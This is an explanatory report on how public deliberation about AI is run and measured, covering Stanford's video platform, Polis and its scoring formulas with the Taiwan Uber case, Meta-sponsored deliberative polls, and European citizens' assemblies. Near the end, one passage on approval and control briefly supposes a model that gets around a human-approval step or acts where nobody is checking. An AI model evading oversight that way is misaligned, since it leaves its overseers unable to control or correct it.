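A live meeting has a fixed amount of speaking time, which time limits share out among participants. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how this works on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video system for small groups that gives each speaker 45 seconds by default. Participants click a button to join a speaking queue that everyone can see. When a speaker's time is up, the microphone passes to the next person, and the previous speaker can rejoin at the back. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds,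 for instance to ask for clarification, which pauses the speaker's clock.

An hour fits 80 turns of 45 seconds, or six to seven each in a group of 12. The limit therefore prevents monologues but still lets people speak several times, although it makes long technical explanations awkward. Organisers can change the limit.

Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations on this platform with at least 100 participants between 2020 and 2025, and 11 of them covered AI. In November 2025, 600 people in India and the United States took part in one on frontier AI and AI wearables.

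### Remedies and their costs

Consultation staff can read every comment before it appears. The CNN.com data suggest that this would help most at the start of a discussion. Where readers had flagged the first post, they flagged 3.1 percent of later posts by other people, compared with 1.7 percent in similar discussions that began well. Where they had flagged the first three posts, they flagged 7.1 percent. Staff could check only the opening comments in each thread, which would take less time than checking them all. But checking delays the conversation, and it puts a ministry in the uncomfortable position of deciding which criticisms of its own proposals the public may read.

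Moderation after posting avoids the delay, but some people will read the abuse before it is removed. Cheng and colleagues caution that banning offenders will exclude some ordinary people who were having a bad day, and Lelkes told the Annenberg School that bans fail because people open new accounts.

Making people wait between posts is a milder measure. On CNN.com, a person who had just written a flagged post was most likely to write another within the next five minutes, and the risk was already falling after ten. Cheng and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the wait, because more patient people may be less abusive to begin with.

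Identity checks might discourage abuse by making people answerable for what they write. Dennis Friess and Christiane Eilders concluded in a 2015 review, summarised by Gelauff and colleagues, that identifying participants would improve civility and rationality but might reduce participation and inclusion. Bor and Petersen's results cast some doubt on the gain in civility, because the hostile people in their studies behaved just as badly offline. Losing participants could seriously weaken a consultation on frontier AI. About a third of the individuals who wrote to NTIA stayed anonymous, and an employee who wants to warn the government about an AI company's safety practices has good reason not to give a name. An organiser could check identities privately and let people post under pseudonyms, which would make it harder for banned users to return.

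The Stanford platform changes the discussion itself by structuring turns so that only one person normally speaks at a time. Its designers left out text chat because it distracted people in early tests. Software transcribes the speech and scores it for toxicity. If the score is too high, the other participants vote on whether there is a problem, and the result goes to a human supervisor, who can message the speaker, mute them temporarily or remove them. Researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to meet in person or on ordinary video calls, both with a human moderator, or on this platform with an automated one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This is good evidence that the platform can support deliberation, but the trial concerned Finnish policy, not AI, and similar shifts in opinion do not show that the groups were equally civil. Gelauff and colleagues built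 the platform and make no claims about how it compares with others.

Speaking in live turns also demands more from people than posting on a comment page does. Everyone must be free at the same time and have a working connection and a quiet place to talk. Gelauff and colleagues note that attendance can be volatile because people easily commit to an online event and can just as easily not show up.

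The most drastic remedy for hostility is to remove replies, as the opinion-mapping platform Polis does. This prevents flame wars in the replies, but it also stops participants from explaining what is wrong with a statement.

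## How does Polis map opinion without letting people reply?

A person who joins a Polis conversation sees the organiser's question and, below it, a short statement by another participant. They click agree, disagree or pass, and another statement appears. They can stop after a few votes or go on for hundreds. If they think a view is missing, they can add a statement of their own. Statements must be under 140 characters, according to *Polis*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that develops the software.

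Polis has no reply button. Someone who objects to "A regulator should test every new AI model for help with weapons" can vote against it and then submit a separate statement, such as "Weapons tests would drive AI developers abroad". Others may vote on both statements, but Polis does not link them, and some people will see only one.

The developers began work on Polis in 2012. Governments, journalists and researchers have since used it, and Anthropic used it in an experiment on draft principles for AI. One of the most widely cited cases concerns Uber in Taiwan. Its subject is very different from frontier AI risk, but researchers have examined the case closely enough to show how the method works.

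### Why the developers left out replies

In *Polis*, the developers' own account of the software, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain that threads let individuals pull a discussion off topic. At a conference in 2022, Colin Megill, one of the founders, gave another reason for leaving out replies. He argued that most people on social media read without writing because composing a post takes effort, whereas almost anyone will click a button. The Uber conversation fits his description, since only about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote a statement.

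In *Computing consensus*, an anthropological study of how the developers talk about Polis, Connor (2026) quotes Megill's remarks and compares them with a 2016 blog post. In the post, Megill gave a more technical reason for not allowing replies, which is that the votes then form a table that a computer can easily analyse.

### From a table of votes to a map

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that statement received. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

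With 100 statements, each participant's row contains 100 numbers, too many to draw. Polis reduces them to two with a standard technique called principal component analysis, which produces the two axes of a map. The first axis is the combination of statements on which people's votes differ most. The second is the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. In a conversation about AI, the first axis might run from people who want to slow development down to people who want to speed it up. The software does not analyse the wording of the statements, so a human has to work out what each axis means.

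Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted only a few times towards the middle of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues concede that the correction is "somewhat ad hoc" and can push people too far out.

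Polis then sorts the people on the map into groups using k-means. It picks a number of central points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. To stop the display from flickering, a new number must come out best four times in a row before the map changes.

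Because the minimum is two, Polis will divide participants into camps even if their opinions form a smooth spectrum.

### Choosing the next statement

Each participant gets statements in a partly random order. The probability that a statement comes up depends on its priority, which Small and colleagues define as:

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *e*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *n*/5))]²

Here *a* is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, *p* is the share who pass, and *n* is the number of votes so far. The statement's extremity, *e*, is how far from the centre of the map someone would land if they had agreed with it and voted on nothing else. Extreme statements help the software place people.

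The last term raises the priority of new statements. It equals 9 when nobody has voted, 2 after 15 votes and about 1.1 after 30. Suppose Polis is choosing between a new statement and one with 60 votes, including 45 agrees and 6 passes. Polis sets *a* and *p* at one half for a statement without votes. If extremity is zero for both, the new statement has a priority of about 5.1 and the older one about 0.4, so the new one is roughly 12 times as likely to appear.

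Once the newness bonus wears off, Polis less often shows statements that most people reject. This saves time when the aim is to find agreement, but it could weaken a conversation about frontier AI, because a good objection to a popular policy may begin with few supporters. The extremity term partly offsets this if the objection appeals strongly to one group.

### Scoring agreement across groups

A simple count of agree votes would let a large group outvote a small one. Polis therefore calculates a separate agreement rate for each group and multiplies the rates together. For each group the rate is:

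(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains why Polis adds one to a group's agree votes and two to its total votes when calculating the agreement rate. The additions set the rate at one half when a group has not voted, and they keep a few early votes from producing an extreme result. For example, one agree vote out of one gives a rate of two-thirds instead of 100 percent. Passes count toward the total, so a pass lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does.

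Suppose that Polis has found one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree votes in the group of 80 | Agree votes in the group of 20 | Overall support | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 4 | 64% | 61/82 × 5/22 | 0.17 |
| Y | 48 | 12 | 60% | 49/82 × 13/22 | 0.35 |

Y ranks higher than X, although fewer people support it, because 60 percent of each group supports Y, while most of the small group rejects X. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score so that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from ranking high. Polis also uses the rates to find statements that set a group apart. People in the large group are about 3.3 times as likely as the others to agree with X, so X is a good summary of where the groups differ.

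The ranking depends on how the software divides people into groups, as the Project acknowledges. If the software had split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between the groups, X would have scored 0.40 and Y 0.36, so X would have ranked first with the same votes.

A score also means little without the number of votes behind it. When there are two groups, a statement with no votes scores 0.25, higher than X's score in the table. Scores from different conversations are not comparable either, since 60 percent support in every group gives about 0.36 with two groups but only 0.08 with five.

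### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

In 2014 protesters known as the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament, partly over secrecy in trade dealings with China. The government then worked with g0v, a network of volunteer programmers, to set up a more open way of making rules, called vTaiwan. The vTaiwan organisers explained an issue to the public, collected opinions on Polis, held a meeting between officials and interested parties, and passed the results to the ministries that would draft any new rules.

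In July 2015, vTaiwan asked whether UberX drivers, who use private cars, needed to follow the same laws as taxis. Its *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars") asked people to begin each statement with "I feel", so that each one would stand on its own and not be a question. It added that the purpose was to find different groups and shared views, not to count heads.

Moats and Tseng later reanalysed the data in *Sorting a Public*. It contained 47,539 votes by 1,737 people on 196 statements. A moderator wrote the first ten statements and later deleted or reworded many of the others, often because they were long or contained more than one opinion. Small and colleagues report that 98 statements and 1,238 people remained after moderation and the seven-vote cut-off.

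Polis found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third, one favourable to Uber and one opposed. The two axes of the final map accounted for 22 percent and 6.2 percent of the variation in votes, so the map left out more than 70 percent of it. Some of the missing variation was probably noise, but some may have been real disagreement.

Both groups wanted safe rides, liability insurance and fair regulation. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services in general.

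The organisers took six joint recommendations to a public meeting on 27 August. Audrey Tang presented the results and warned that some of them contradicted one another, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015). The transport ministry and Uber then each spoke for 15 minutes, followed by Taiwan Taxi, a large taxi company.

The speakers had quite different ideas of what fair regulation required, all of them compatible with a vote in favour of it. Uber's representatives pointed out that 80 to 90 percent of participants wanted new rules, and argued that the existing ones did not suit people who drove their own cars part-time. The ministry's official thought Taiwan already had the kind of licensing that other countries were adopting. Taiwan Taxi complained that its drivers had to charge the metered fare while Uber could raise prices at busy times.

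Unlike the Polis participants, people at the meeting could press each other for details. Uber promised NT$20 million of insurance protection in its slides, and one man asked which company provided it. Uber's representatives said an international policy would pay if the driver's own cover ran out, and that nobody had yet made a claim. When he asked again, they admitted they had not brought the policy. Later in the meeting, Uber promised to give it to the minister's office for review. The Polis votes showed wide support for insurance, but they couldn't have shown whether Uber had enough.

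In an interview on archive.tw's *Audrey Tang*, Tang recalls asking each party in turn whether it would compromise and recording the answers on a whiteboard. According to Shareable, an online magazine, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. Taiwan Taxi offered better service in return for prices that could vary with demand. The government agreed in May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus from Polis, though its dispute with Uber continued.

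### Is this deliberation?

Small and colleagues describe Polis as a way to extend deliberation to very large groups. Polis shows people competing views, as Fishkin's definition of deliberation requires, and it may well show them more than they would hear from friends. But the 140-character limit on statements leaves little room for an argument, and no expert corrects a false statement before people vote on it. vTaiwan's organisers provided background reading, but people could vote without opening it.

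Participants do exchange views to some extent. Moats and Tseng found that statements often came in waves that seemed to answer earlier ones. After several people had praised Uber's low prices and good service, someone wrote that its pricing method was hard to understand, and others then defended its protections for passengers. However, Small and colleagues note that early participants miss anything added later unless they come back, so they may not see the answers to their statements.

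A high score can also hide a disagreement. Opponents of Uber in Taiwan rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a fixed questionnaire might have included only the divisive wording. It is one if the aim is to find a starting point for talks. But the milder statement does not address who is to blame, and an official who read only the list of agreements would not know that people disagreed about that.

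Connor reproduces the ten statements with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes in a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One that was easy to agree with called for more competitive internet prices without mentioning what anyone would have to give up to get them, and it won by 481 votes to 17. But people also voted by 509 to 23 for a specific rule that a council could adopt, which would bar officials from voting on building projects they have connections to.

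The same thing could easily happen in a conversation about frontier AI. "Companies should report serious AI incidents quickly" would probably win support in every group. "Companies should report a dangerous flaw within a day, even if nobody has fixed it" might divide the groups, but the drafters of the Manchester Compact would learn much more from the votes on it. Polis lets organisers supply statements like this at the start. They would then need to study the divided votes as carefully as the agreements.

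The choice of question also matters. Small and colleagues advise against narrow yes-or-no questions and admit Polis is poor at ranking options. "What worries you about the most powerful AI models?" would suit Polis better than "Should a regulator be able to block the most powerful AI models?" People could answer vTaiwan's question about UberX with a yes or no, and Moats and Tseng think this made two opposing camps more likely.

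Moats and Tseng also suspect that showing people the two groups hardened the division. The software settled on two groups slightly before the statements became more plainly for or against Uber. That order gives some support to their suspicion, but the voters may already have been moving apart. Moats and Tseng's own maps include only agree votes, so they could understate how divided participants were.

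Connor goes further and argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus", because it looks for agreement in votes on isolated statements instead of letting people build it through discussion. She describes a civic association in the Netherlands that stopped using Polis after one trial. Its leader saw no connection between the statements the software had grouped as consensus, and was also concerned about data protection. Connor bases her argument mainly on the developers' public statements, so it provides little evidence about how carefully participants think before they vote.

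The developers reasonably reply that Polis is meant to be only one part of a consultation. The Computational Democracy Project says organisers usually hand the results to a group of citizens, officials or other interested people for discussion. At the Uber meeting, the host described the work so far as "stage zero opinion collection", with actual discussion still to come. In the Polis handbook, the project also addresses "the danger of engineering false consensus".

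This defence makes the later discussion essential. In Taiwan, the few dozen people in the room could question each other, but most of the 1,737 voters had only clicked buttons. Their votes helped set the agenda and gave the companies a reason to compromise. But by the definition used here, the votes did not count as considered input unless the voters had thought the issue through elsewhere.

Polis now chooses which statements to show by priority, but it did not do so during the Uber conversation, so moderators had to keep the number of statements down by hand. That number is still the method's main constraint, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Scale*. Someone who votes on 50 of 10,000 statements has covered only 0.5 percent of them, and Polis must fill in the missing votes. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes the developers'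 tests of language models as an aid, and mySociety lists a preview of "Pol.is 2.0" with its *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session*.

Showing people a better choice of statements may help them find opposing views. But Polis does not survey participants before and after they take part, so an organiser cannot tell whether reading other people's statements changed anyone's mind.

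## How do deliberative polls change people's views on AI?

A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after they deliberate, which Polis does not do. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which Fishkin directs, has used the method to study opinions on chatbots, AI agents, AI glasses and a state AI law, often in partnership with Meta. Most of the questions had little to do with frontier AI risk. The most relevant were about how much an AI system should do without a person's approval.

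### From the first survey to the second

Meta's 2023 Community Forum on chatbots shows how the method works. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage. Fishkin and Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, contributed to the report.

Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, where it has many users. The polling firm YouGov then surveyed about 16,300 members of its online panels, and a third of them said they would like to join a weekend of discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which was meant to answer both surveys without a briefing or discussion. 1,545 people attended, and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

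Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, they alternated between small-group discussions in their own language and plenary sessions where experts answered the groups' questions. The groups did not have to agree or write recommendations. The result of a deliberative poll is the participants' answers to the second survey, which analysts weight so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education.

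### How the platform runs a discussion

Gelauff and colleagues explain that Stanford's platform sends prompts to get quiet people to talk, because its speaking queue and time limit do not do this. If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, the whole group sees a prompt. Someone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private one, which may ask for their reaction to the briefing argument the group has discussed least.

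The arguments for and against each proposal stay on the screen beside the video. Anyone can ask to move on to the next proposal, and the group does so if more than half of those who respond agree. If a group runs 20 percent over its time, the software moves it on without a vote. In the last 15 minutes each person can write a question for the experts, and the group ranks the questions, improves the best ones and picks two. The organisers can then use software to combine similar questions from different groups into a short list for the panel.

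The platform does not correct false statements, and Stanford tells the human moderators of its face-to-face polls not to correct them either. This keeps the moderator neutral. But if someone says that any chatbot can already design a virus, the claim goes uncorrected unless another participant or an expert challenges it. Few members of a small group would know enough about frontier AI to do that.

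### Views on chatbots in 2023 and agents in 2024

The table shows the proposal on which support changed most in each country in 2023, along with the largest changes in two later polls.

| Poll | Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | Chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service, even if the user is not informed | 42% | 30% |
| Germany, 2023 | Chatbots should draw on the views of the user's national organisations, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 58% | 70% |
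| Spain, 2023 | Chatbots should be human-like | 38% | 54% |
| US, 2023 | A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | 43% | 58% |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Large platforms should have to disclose the AI algorithms they use for content and data analysis | 83% | 56% |
| US, 2025 | Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 63% | 80% |

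The four countries still differed after deliberation. Spanish participants became more favorable toward human-like chatbots, while German participants became slightly less so. Opposition to the secret use of past conversations grew in all four countries, rising from 36 to 52 percent in the United States.

Some of the increases in support come from people who had no opinion at first. The share of Germans who thought informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26 to 37 percent, while opposition stayed at about 50 percent. The share answering "don't know" fell from 13 to 5 percent, so many of the new supporters may have been undecided before.

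The October 2024 forum covered AI agents and was held in five other countries (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey). Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research centre that houses the lab, reports that about 900 people took part, with a control group of about 1,000. Participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers, and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users could not see what the agents were doing.

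The largest shifts with published figures were in opinions of AI in general. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in four of the countries, but by only 1 point in South Africa (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

### Agents, glasses and Colorado's law in 2025

In November 2025 the lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal helped organise it. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before finalising an action.

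This finding is the closest to frontier AI risk, but the published evidence for it is thin. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) both summarise the results in words, without percentages or a comparison with a control group. A regulator can't tell from them whether most of the doubters came to support the approval requirement or only a few did.

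In the same month, the lab and Meta held a separate forum on "Frontier AI and AI Wearables". Its main proposals were about glasses with built-in AI, despite the title. Among the 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically choose when to record rose from 55 to 73 percent, and support for letting the wearer control both functions rose from 73 to 86 percent. The lab also polled about 250 people in India, who slightly preferred governments to set the rules for public places, whereas Americans preferred to leave the choice to individuals. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* presents this contrast as one of the main results.

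In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on Colorado's AI law. The law covers predictive software used in decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing, but does not cover generative AI. The topic is therefore only distantly related to frontier AI risk, though participants did discuss developers' legal duties, which frontier AI laws also have to define.

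The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports separate control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. It describes the topics and the design but gives no opinion figures. A group of 52 is also small enough for chance to affect the results considerably. The timing was good because legislators could still change the law. Government Technology reports that Colorado had passed it in 2024 but delayed enforcement until 30 June 2026.

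### Taiwan's deliberation on false information

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met on the Stanford platform to discuss how large internet platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity" (the accuracy and reliability of what people see online). The government had sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Staff chose participants from these replies to match the population on gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. Even so, 88 percent of the participants had been to college.

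Most proposals began with support from more than 80 percent of participants, and that support fell slightly. The exception was the duty to disclose algorithms, for which support fell by 27 percentage points. The ministry describes the general pattern as a move towards caution.

Participants also became more likely to see both sides of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact on their daily lives rose by 9 points to 77 percent, and the share who saw a negative impact rose by 19 points to 35 percent. This is a reason to be careful with the Meta forums, whose published comparison between countries covers only positive impact. Support for AI rose in all ten national samples, but worries might have risen too.

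Deliberation did not resolve the organisers' central question of whether to strengthen self-regulation by platforms or supervision by the government. Afterwards, 85 percent of participants agreed that platforms should bear the "primary responsibility" for information integrity, and 86 percent agreed that the government should. At least 71 percent must have agreed with both, which was possible because participants rated each statement separately and did not have to choose. A poll on frontier AI could have the same problem if the organisers asked about fast access to new models and strict testing in separate questions.

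### Did people learn anything?

The organisers asked factual questions in both surveys to see whether people had learned from the event. The table shows results from the United States and, for comparison, the largest gain in 2023, which was in Germany.

| Question | Poll | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an AI "hallucination" (a false answer that a model makes up)? | Germany, 2023 | 40% | 60% |
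| The same question | US, 2023 | 34% | 50% |
| The same question | US, 2025 | 38% | 55% |
| What is frontier AI? | US, 2025 | 51% | 79% |
| How do AI models learn? | US, 2025 | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data do language models use? | US, 2025 | 12% | 13% |

People clearly learned some vocabulary but much less about how the technology works, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab acknowledges in its report. In Taiwan, the average quiz score rose by only half a question. Chang and colleagues found that correct answers increased mainly as "don't know" answers fell, which suggests that people were more often filling gaps in their knowledge than correcting false beliefs.

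The quizzes are weak evidence of why people changed their minds, because someone can learn what a hallucination is and then change their view of human-like chatbots for an unrelated reason. Chang and colleagues left a fuller analysis of people's reasons to later reports.

Transcripts are better evidence of considered input because they contain participants' reasons. In the American discussions of AI glasses, participants objected to constant recording because it would capture bystanders who had not agreed to it, and because the data might leak. They also proposed exceptions that would let the glasses turn themselves on in an emergency, or describe the surroundings to a blind person without asking for permission each time. A designer could use a conclusion as specific as "no automatic recording, except in these cases."

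### What control groups can show

A control group helps separate the effect of the forum from that of outside events, such as a scandal involving a chatbot. The analysts calculate a "difference in differences":

effect = (participants' change) − (controls' change)

In Brazil, for example, participants' average support for the secret use of past conversations fell by 1.06 points, from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group's average rose by about 0.09 points, so the estimated effect of the forum is a drop of 1.15 points.

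By this measure, the 2023 forum had a statistically significant effect on 7 of 36 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results per country. So the forum changed opinions, but the analysts detected no effect on most proposals. Chang and colleagues reply that a view people still hold after hearing all the counter-arguments is also a considered judgment. That is reasonable, but an unchanged answer could equally come from someone who paid no attention.

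The control groups also had flaws. Only 39 percent of those invited to the forum attended, whereas 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to give up a weekend may be more open to changing their minds than people willing only to fill in a survey. In Germany, participants and controls already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. Losing participants can be a worse problem. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that only 271 of the 570 people in the two groups of an Indian poll completed the final survey.

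One way around the problem is to have both groups deliberate. Gelauff and colleagues describe an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and others in which two groups discussed different topics on the platform. Each group could serve as the other's control, and everyone in both had been willing to take part.

The later polls offer weaker comparisons. The report on the American discussions of AI glasses compares participants with controls only before the event, when the two groups had similar views, so it doesn't show how the controls' views changed afterwards. Taiwan's ministry does not mention a control group.

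Even a perfect control group of this kind would show only that the event as a whole changed opinions. The controls had no briefing, no discussion and no experts, so any of the three could have caused the change. To find out whether discussion adds anything, organisers would need another group that only reads the briefing.

### Online and face-to-face results

Online polls are cheaper because nobody has to travel, and they can reach people who cannot leave home for a weekend. The Finnish trial found similar opinion shifts online and in person. According to Gelauff and colleagues, a second trial, by Mirko Reul and colleagues in Nepal, mostly found the same. The Nepalese participants discussed agricultural policy on a version of the platform with sound but no video.

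Both trials compared formats, not lengths, and most of the AI polls were short. Scheduled small-group time was about two hours in Taiwan, two and a half in the forum on agents and just under four in the 2023 forum, compared with nearly six in Finland. A traditional face-to-face deliberative poll lasts several days. Gelauff and colleagues add that online participants miss the conversations over meals and coffee, which often help people understand each other better. The trials are good evidence that meeting online does not prevent opinion change, but they can't show that two hours are enough for a subject as difficult as frontier AI.

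### Who sets the terms of the discussion

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result by leaving out an argument. The lab tries to prevent this by having outsiders check the material. Reviewers for the forum on agents included academics from two Indian institutions and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group. Some of them also answered participants' questions. In Taiwan, a project team wrote the briefing with advice from seven experts.

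Outside review should catch errors and obvious bias, but participants still depend heavily on a single set of materials. In the American forum on AI glasses, 57 percent of participants used a chatbot to prepare. Its only source was the briefing, so its answers could not cover any danger the briefing left out.

The choice of questions is harder to check. The proposals on AI glasses covered when the glasses should record and who should make the rules for using them, but not whether companies should sell them at all. Siu expects the 2026 forum on agents to cover more topics and says that more companies are joining. More sponsors make it less likely that one company's interests will determine the agenda, but all AI companies share some interests, such as avoiding a question on whether to delay their next model.

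Companies may also benefit from the event itself. During the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60 to 71 percent, and their views of AI improved. Some of that improvement may have come from trying the product or enjoying the weekend rather than from weighing arguments.

### Social pressure and fading effects

People in a group may drift towards what most of the others seem to think. Stanford's method limits this by not asking participants to agree. Moderators aren't allowed to call for a show of hands, and votes on the platform are anonymous and only about procedure, such as whether to move on. Participants then give their final opinions in a survey and don't have to defend them to the group. Some pressure remains, because they have still heard what the others think. In the forum on AI glasses, 20 percent of the Americans agreed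 that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

The lab says its forum on agents can provide "durable steers" for a fast-moving field. That would require participants' opinions to last after the event, which two surveys are not enough to test. Participants in the 2023 forum and in Taiwan took the second survey after deliberating and were not surveyed again, so it is unknown whether they went back to their earlier views.

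Considered opinions can also go out of date when circumstances change. After deliberating in 2023, 54 percent of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In a new sample in 2025, 38 percent thought so before deliberating and 47 percent afterwards. Because the two samples were made up of different people, the fall does not show that any individual's opinion changed, but it does suggest that a government should not rely on a two-year-old poll about AI, however carefully the participants thought.

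### Questions about approval and control

The forum on agents has some relevance to frontier AI risk because requiring an agent to get approval before it acts is a form of human control. But participants were thinking of an agent that works for its user and waits when told to. Loss of control would involve a model that finds a way around the approval step or acts where nobody is checking. A participant's wish to approve every payment doesn't show what they think a regulator should do about such a model.

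One of the Taiwanese proposals came closer to the powers that members of the US Congress want for a regulator. It would let the government suspend an AI system that broke information-integrity standards until the system had been reviewed and corrected. Support fell from 90 percent before the deliberation to 84 percent after it, so a large majority still backed suspension after hearing the arguments against it. Because the proposal addressed false information, the result doesn't show whether people would accept a similar power over models that help with weapons.

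A deliberative poll could ask participants the question about weapons directly and let them hear from experts for and against blocking a model that fails a test. The briefing would have to explain how evaluators test a model, how reliable the tests are and the downsides of a delay. Participants in the forum on agents discussed a simpler subject in small groups for two and a half hours.

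## What can a citizens' assembly add with more time?

A citizens' assembly gives its members days to work on a subject, while most of the deliberative polls on AI gave participants hours. Members spend much of that time writing recommendations together. Organisers often call a smaller assembly a "panel" or a "jury". Groups of this kind discussed AI in Belgium and Ireland in 2024 and in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. None of the three was about frontier AI risk, but all reached conclusions about human oversight.

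### From the lottery to the final vote

The Swiss assembly described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) went through all the usual stages. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot, designed the process.

The assembly's organisers invited people at 7,000 random addresses, supplied by Switzerland's statistical office, to answer a survey about AI. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers at random, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and political views.

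The first weekend, 1 and 2 November, was mainly for learning. Members talked about their own use of AI and agreed on rules for the discussion. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. On the second day the members questioned Salathé and another expert, then split into small groups to write down the issues that mattered most to them. By evening they had eight clusters of issues.

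Two weeks later the members cut the eight issues to five, merging some that overlapped. Five working groups each took one issue, set objectives and drafted proposals, some for society at large and some for politicians. On the last day the whole assembly debated the drafts and voted where it had to choose between them. An editor changed the wording on a large screen while the members watched. The assembly finished with 20 proposals.

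### Recommendations instead of percentages

Unlike participants in a poll, members of an assembly decide what to write about and can attach reasons and conditions. The Swiss organisers ran both a survey and an assembly. In the survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly. The assembly gave officials more to work with by describing some of the institutions that could do this, including a new federal office for AI and an independent body to audit companies and other users.

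However, written recommendations can hide disagreement. The Irish jury voted on a five-point scale of "Love it, Like it, Live with it, Lament it, Loathe it", according to *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025). A recommendation passed if at least 80 percent of jurors chose one of the first three options. With all 24 jurors voting, a recommendation could pass with 20 votes even if all 20 were "Live with it".

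The Belgian panel dealt with this problem by recording objections. One member thought that making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs would mainly punish research. Another agreed with the message on human oversight but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to join in the debate. Readers can learn more about the dissent from these notes than from a vote count. The notes appear in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

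### Conclusions on oversight and risk

| | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Belgium, 2024 | Ireland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Drawn from | 177 volunteers, after 7,000 letters | 1,170 volunteers, after 16,200 letters | 371 applicants, after an open call |
| Meetings | Four days over two weekends | Three weekends | Six online sessions and one weekend |
| Subject | AI in general | The development of AI in Europe | AI in healthcare |
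| Result | 20 proposals | Nine key messages | 25 recommendations |

Many people in French-speaking Switzerland were already worried about dangers close to frontier AI risk. In the survey, 81 percent were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and 63 percent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly addressed the first concern by proposing a federal task force of politicians, police and independent experts to fight cybercrime. It addressed the second only in the preamble to its report, where, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", members called for limits on the ability of AI systems to make decisions autonomously. None of the 20 proposals sets such a limit or specifies who should enforce it. The members had chosen to work on five issues, which were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations,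 and responsible use.

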